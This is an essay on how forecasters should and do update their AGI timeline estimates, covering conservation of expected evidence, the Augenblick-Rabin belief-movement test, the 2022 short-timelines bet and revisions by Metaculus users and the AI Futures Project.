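Carlsmith compares the mistake to that of young men who go to war knowing that trenches are horrible and are shocked when they get there. He noticed it in himself in April 2023, when a paper about 25 AI characters living in a simulated town made him feel more strongly that he might be living in a simulation. But a friend had predicted such programs months earlier, and he hadn't doubted the prediction.

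The argument depends on the later fear being reasonable. People with a phobia of flying know they will think a crash is more likely once they are on the plane, but that's no reason to raise their estimate today. Carlsmith says that whether to trust a later estimate is a judgement call. He trusts his future self about AI because he will have seen more by then, and he thinks he should also trust that self if he ends up less scared. Someone who expects to overreact to a clever demonstration has good reason to trust their earlier estimate instead.

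Conservation of expected evidence also limits how likely people should think they are to become much more worried. A belief should have at most a 1/*x* chance of ever becoming *x* times as large, so at most a 50% chance of doubling and a 10% chance of growing tenfold. Otherwise the average of the later probabilities would exceed today's. Carlsmith applies this limit to a very small estimate, the philosopher David Thorstad's one in five million for AI risk. Anyone who holds that estimate should see at most a one in 50,000 chance of ever reaching 1%. If they would move to 1% after seeing an unexpectedly impressive model, and they think the chance of seeing one is higher than one in 50,000, their current estimate is too low.

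He uses his own 2021 estimate as a cautionary example. He had put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance of sufficiently advanced AI systems by then at 65%. Together these implied a risk of under 8% if such systems were built, so he was predicting that he would be about 92% confident of survival when faced with machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion. On reflection, he expected to be far more frightened than that, and he soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

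Some sceptics should still expect to become more worried. Carlsmith credits the researcher Katja Grace with an example in which a person in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles down the river. If there isn't one, a sign at the one-mile point will say so. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill, so the chance of death is 8%. Four times in five there will be no sign, and the chance will rise to 10%. The person can therefore rightly expect to become more worried about something that probably won't happen. In the same way, someone who thinks AGI is likely by 2070 and probably safe should expect their worry to rise as AGI gets closer. But in the river example, the justified increase is only two percentage points. Someone who reaches the one-mile point, sees no sign and jumps to 50% has either learned something else or started with the wrong number.

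Carlsmith thinks people should say "oops" and change their estimate if the old one was wrong. He warns against keeping a new estimate low to look consistent with an old one. Few people who give a probability have thought through every future in which they might revise it. In his comic example, someone pressed for the probability that a potato will be the next president says one in 10^50, then corrects this to one in 10^40. Under the 1/*x* rule, that revision should almost never happen, but pointing this out teaches nothing about rationality.

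### When a large update is right

Even a sensible starting probability may need to change enormously. Mark Xu points out in *Strong evidence is common* (2021) that this happens whenever someone introduces themselves. Suppose one person in a million is called Mark Xu. After he gives his name, most people would bet at 20:1 that his driving licence shows that name. Moving from odds of 1:1,000,000 to 20:1 takes a likelihood ratio of 20 million, which here comes from one short sentence. Xu thinks people who work through Bayes' rule step by step may end up with probabilities too close to 50%, because such ratios look absurd when written down.

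Readers pointed out that counting the name again when Xu gives it to a second person would mostly be double counting, and that a licence can't make anyone more than 99.9% sure of someone's identity if one person in a thousand is an impostor with a perfect forgery. One reader concluded that strong evidence more often makes an unlikely idea worth considering than makes a plausible idea nearly certain. *Weak Evidence is Common*, a parody, replaces the question about a name with "are you evil?", where the answer "no" gives a ratio of less than 2 because evil people would say it too.

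AI news contains both kinds of evidence. For Johnston, Gato was like the name, because a working system settled whether anyone would build one. A company's claim that its new model is a big step towards AGI is more like the denial of being evil, because the company would probably make that claim whether or not it was true.

In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) used a controlled experiment and data from betting and financial markets, and found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. If that holds for AI news, Alexander's complaint about overreaction would apply to most headlines, and Yudkowsky's complaint about delay would apply to the few results that deserved a large update.

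### Measuring too much and too little movement

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) offers a way to check whether people change their minds too much without having to judge how far each piece of news should have moved them. It measures movement by squaring each change in a probability and adding up the squares. It measures uncertainty as p(1−p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a Bayesian whose starting probabilities are right, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. If the person eventually learns the answer, uncertainty falls to zero, so the expected movement is p(1−p) at the starting probability.

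Suppose the forecast on a question starts at 20%, so p(1−p) = 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. An early clue will move the forecast to either 0% or 40%, with equal chances, and the answer will come afterwards.

| Path | Chance | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| 20% → 0% | 50% | 0.2² = 0.04 |
| 20% → 40% → 0% | 30% | 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.20 |
| 20% → 40% → 100% | 20% | 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.40 |

Weighted by their chances, these movements average 0.02 + 0.06 + 0.08 = 0.16, as they should, though no single path has a movement of 0.16. Someone who overreacts to the encouraging clue and goes to 60% instead of 40% would average 0.24, 50% more than the right amount. Someone who underreacts and goes only to 30% would average 0.15.

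A single path can look suspicious if it moves too much. A Bayesian who starts at 20% has at most a 5% chance of a total movement above 3.2, which is roughly nine swings between 20% and 80%. There is no comparable limit for a path that moves too little. A forecast that slides from 20% to zero in twenty equal steps has a movement of only 0.002, and a Bayesian could easily produce it, as the die example shows. When a zero comes up in that example, the forecast jumps to 100%, and those jumps raise the average movement across all cases. An observer who sees only one question can't tell whether the forecaster had allowed for such a jump.

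The averages become informative with many questions. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to over 3,400 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do so in the second half as well. The organisers paid these volunteers for taking part, not for accuracy. On the whole they changed their forecasts too much, the opposite of what Yudkowsky saw in the crowd on Metaculus.

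The same test would be hard to run on the AGI timelines that started the dispute, because they are dates. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a Bayesian could be very likely to produce any given sequence of expected values, however erratic, if we don't know how wide a range of outcomes that person considered possible. A three-year shift is large for a forecaster who was sure of the date to within five years, but small for one whose range ran from 2025 to 2100. Yes-or-no questions avoid this problem, but they recommend their main test only when the total movement is at least 3. Reaching that takes about 19 resolved questions if each starts at 20%.

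## Have people overreacted to AI news so far?

Nobody can score an AGI forecast until AGI arrives, so for now the evidence comes from people who publicly changed their minds and made claims that can be partly checked against later events. The best-documented case dates from April 2022, around the time of the first sharp drop in Metaculus's AGI timeline.

### An alarm raised and withdrawn

Within about a week, Google announced PaLM, OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, and robotics researchers showed language models planning a robot's actions. An anonymous user of the forum LessWrong reacted with *[RETRACTED] It’s time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022). The user gave a probability above 30% that AI would reach "extremely dangerous levels of capability" within three to seven years. The user asked the leaders of effective altruism to raise an alarm among AI experts, who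 could then press for limits on computing power.

On 10 April the author called the post "rash and ill-conceived" and withdrew the call for an alarm, but kept the probability estimate. Several readers had objected to the lack of a plan. One feared that effective altruists would use up their influence and achieve nothing. Another thought that even a successful alarm would mostly produce hasty bans, meant to show that governments were doing everything they could. The author said that such comments had prompted the change of mind.

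### The bet on seven milestones

Barnett and Besiroglu (2022), in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, called the 30% claim "strongly overstated" and offered to bet up to $1,000 against it. They would lose if AI reached at least two of seven milestones by the deadline. Matthew Barnett later went back over all seven and was shocked at how poorly they had chosen:

| Milestone | Barnett's later view |
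|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | Guessing alone scores 25%, and the trend pointed past 90% within a few years |
| A training run using 10^30 calculations, or hardware worth $1 billion | Likely if computing power kept doubling every six months |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems are routine |
| Over 80% of the hardest APPS programming problems at the first attempt | Incorrect programs could pass the tests |
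| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Perhaps easier than Paul Christiano had suggested |
| A robot that washes dishes and puts them away at nearly human speed | Probably still a sound bet |
| Under one major mistake per 100,000 miles by Tesla's self-driving system | Most people drive much further than that in a lifetime |

Tomás B. took one bet, which ran to 1 January 2026 at even money, with $500 on each side. Nathan Helm-Burger took the other, which ran to 1 January 2030 at 3:1 in the sceptics' favour, risking $1,500 to win $500.

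One reader pointed out that someone could believe the post and still refuse both bets. The post had given dangerous AI a little over a 30% chance, but the first bet was worth taking only for someone who gave the milestones more than a 50% chance, and the second only above 75%. Barnett answered that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who gave dangerous AI a 30% chance should give the milestones a much higher one. That is a fair reply, but it means the bets mainly tested how quickly AI would master benchmarks.

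Barnett's confidence dropped later in 2022, after a Google model did well on MATH. He had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH as very difficult, and on a previous record of only 6.9%. When he downloaded the problems, he found many that ordinary calculation software could solve, and realised the old record came from a version of GPT-2, an early and much weaker model. He now gave himself a 50% chance of winning the 2026 bet and a 25% chance of winning the 2030 one, the break-even point at 3:1 odds. But he brought his median date for AGI forward by only a few years, because he mainly concluded that MATH had "turned out to be surprisingly easy". Someone who had taken the bet replied that if existing models had this much unnoticed ability, that was also a reason to expect AGI sooner.

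Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, although he didn't think he had strictly lost yet. Tamay Besiroglu conceded on 23 December. They would almost certainly have lost the 2026 bet anyway. OpenAI's o1 scored above 90% on a sample of MATH problems in 2024, and AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025.

Barnett conceded but did not adopt the post's view. Over two years, his median date for AI that scores very highly on college exams moved from about 2030 to 2025. His median for AI that radically transforms human life moved from about 2070 to 2047, and he kept it that late because regulation, war or other setbacks might cause long delays.

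### Was the alarm right?

The post's window of three to seven years runs from April 2025 to April 2029, so its forecast is still unresolved. It gave dangerous AI a 30% chance of arriving in that window. If dangerous AI does arrive by then, the result will favour the post by 3 to 1 over someone who said 10%. If it doesn't, the result will favour the other forecaster by 9 to 7. Either result would be weak evidence about who was the better judge.

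There is better evidence that forecasters in 2022 expected too little of AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a tournament held that year with 169 participants, some of them experts and some "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records. It gives the probabilities they had assigned to four results that AI went on to achieve:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
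|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four mistakes are not independent, since a general improvement in language models would raise all the scores together. But the participants expected too much progress on green hydrogen and on capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't simply slow to believe in new technology. Across all resolved questions, individual forecasters did no better than a formula that just extended the current trend.

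That week's papers were still probably weak evidence. One commenter on the post had expected AGI in 60 to 90 years, then shortened this to 40 to 60 after DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, and to 15 to 30 after GPT-2. By 2022 the commenter put an 80% chance on 2 to 15 years, and said the new papers had reinforced that view but hadn't been a surprise. Another reader wondered whether laboratories had timed their announcements for a conference, which would make several in one week less remarkable, but couldn't find a deadline that clearly explained it. The 30% may have been reasonable, but the trend of the previous years supported it much better than the week's news did.

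Three years later, a commenter wrote that the post had been right, that the people who disagreed had lost their bets, and that ChatGPT came out a month after the retraction. It actually came out more than seven months after, in November 2022. The lost bets also don't show that an alarm without a plan would have achieved anything. If Alexander is right that dramatic events help people act together, the release of ChatGPT was a much better opportunity to raise an alarm, because the public could try the technology for themselves.

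### AGI timelines since 2022

Metaculus's medians have moved back and forth since then. The table covers two Metaculus questions, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* and the more demanding *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). The 2023 figure comes from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, and the February 2026 figure comes from a copy kept by Longterm Wiki.

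| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | – | 2036 |
| December 2022 | October 2027 | – |
| 2023 | January 2026 | – |
| Late 2024 to early 2025 | December 2026 | April 2030 |
| Autumn 2025 | October 2027 | – |
| February 2026 | – | April 2033 |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The latest forecasts still cover a wide range of dates. The middle 50% of the Metaculus users' forecast runs from September 2026 to November 2029 for weakly general AI, and from March 2028 to October 2036 for general AI.

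The median forecast date for weakly general AI is almost back where it was in December 2022. The median date for general AI moved later by three years over about a year, then earlier by more than two years within months. The passage of time might explain one year of the delay, but it can't explain the other two or the reversal.

New forecasters may account for part of this, as they may have in April 2022. The number of people on the general AI question grew from 1,499 to about 1,800 while the median moved later, and we can't tell from the median alone how many existing users changed their minds. Surveys of AI researchers have a similar problem. AI Impacts found that the expected wait for human-level AI fell by one to five decades between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, but the number of participants also grew from about 700 to 2,778, and the survey drew on six publication venues instead of two.

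The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the same 264 people's answers nine months apart. Participants rated how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards score 7 and electricity scores 8. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of the participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer, so there is little sign of large swings in response to news. In the second round, the median expert expected AGI by 2050, assuming it came this century.

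People who publish AGI forecasts have changed their predictions more. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts forecasters who gave at least two dated predictions using roughly similar definitions. In 2023 and 2024, most moved their forecasts earlier. In 2025, only Benjamin Todd did so, while several others, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, moved theirs later. From January to April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast moved it earlier.

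The forecasts in the chart moved together, which looks like herding, and the forecasters do read each other's work. But they also saw the same model releases, so their forecasts might have moved together even if they had worked in isolation. The chart leaves out anyone who published only one forecast, and those people may have changed their minds less.

### Two reversals at the AI Futures Project

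The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, explains its revisions in enough detail for others to check them. Its best-known work is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI soon takes over AI research. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median forecast for when this would happen moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing. The scenario kept the earlier date partly because Kokotajlo still thought 2027 was the most likely single year. When newspapers later reported that he had pushed back his forecast for the destruction of humanity, the AI Futures Project complained that the reports contained substantial errors.

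At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it to write code. In April they moved their medians to mid-2028 and mid-2030. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites as its main evidence the time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length, in human working time, of the software tasks it can complete with a given reliability. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how long this length takes to double from 5.5 months to 4.

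Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At one doubling every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. This part of the revision depends on one person's impression of a new model, so it is more open to Alexander's complaint than the part based on measurements.

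Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) report in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts hardly changed in August, although they had added new ways to estimate the date, based on company revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo then gave even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. A company that had reached this milestone would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

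Less than three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that every author expected the superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

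People whose model gave something a chance of under 4% should change their minds a lot if it did happen. But METR's estimate was rough, and METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. At the low end, AI would account for a speed-up of only about 1.2 times, which Lifland and colleagues use for May 2026 in one of their own calculations. They support their forecast with several extrapolations, most of which give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. But several of these start from the same recent speed-up or from Anthropic's own data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

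Earlier in 2026 the blog Second Thoughts had argued that *AI 2027* was further behind schedule than its authors' headline figure of 65% implied. By their own scoring, the boost from AI was only 17% of what they had predicted by then. In November they put the acceleration due to AI five months ahead of the scenario. The two comparisons may not use the same measure. Still, a change from far behind to ahead within months means that either AI research sped up abruptly or nobody can measure the boost very well yet. The November revision is reasonable if research did speed up, but too large if the measurements are poor.

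### Reactions to disappointment and to hype

Some releases persuade people that AGI is further away. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) describes how OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had this effect on one researcher. GPT-5 probably didn't use a much better pretrained model, meaning one that had learned more from its initial training on huge amounts of text. The researcher took this as some evidence that OpenAI expected little from further pretraining compared with reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. If the length of the tasks AI can complete kept doubling every 170 days, AI would be able to do month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years. The researcher now thought AGI was less likely to arrive within three years.

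Progress over the next nine months was faster than the extrapolation, which implies a time horizon of about 26 minutes in August 2025 and 1 hour 20 minutes by May 2026, counting a month as 167 working hours. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that in May METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. The institute's panel of experts had just predicted 3.4 hours for the end of the year. METR had revised its test in the meantime, so the comparison is rough. The later progress also doesn't prove that the reaction to GPT-5 was a mistake, because anyone who had allowed for a big jump in 2025 had to lower their expectations when a major release didn't bring one.

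Advice to discount exciting results can quickly go out of date. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) complained that every few months a new benchmark result excites journalists and "nuance gets left behind". It criticized a summary of a survey about when AI would match superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting ability. Good Judgment argued that the full report was much less bullish than the summary, and that the best forecasts would come from people and AI together. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it had a reason to prefer that conclusion. By November, Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reported that AI forecasters equalled or beat the best humans on ForecastBench and in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest. Good Judgment may have been right about the survey, but a reader who took its piece as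 a reason to expect slow progress would have been wrong within nine months.

### Why people might do both

Augenblick and colleagues found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. They start from the idea that people know which direction to shift their beliefs but not how far. People who are unsure how strong a piece of evidence is may treat it as moderate, so a likelihood ratio of 1.05 might feel like 2, and a ratio of 50 might feel like 10.

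Whether people overreact also depends on the question they are trying to answer. Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, gave participants the same kind of information for two tasks. Participants reacted too little when they had to infer the hidden state that had produced a signal, but too much when they had to revise a forecast of what would come next. If this carries over to AI, someone who reads about a strong new model might be too slow to conclude that progress has sped up, yet expect too much from the next release.

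In these experiments, people judge evidence for themselves, but many people get their AGI timelines partly from others. In October 2022, 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong answered a survey about whom they deferred to on AGI timelines. They most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for a long report on the subject. The respondents were volunteers, and some may have wanted to seem independent. One reader of the results said that even a view that felt like their own was largely shaped by knowing that Cotra said 2040 or 2050 and that Kokotajlo said five to seven years. Both forecasters appear in FutureSearch's chart. When either changes their forecast, some of the people who defer to them will probably change theirs too, without any new evidence of their own.
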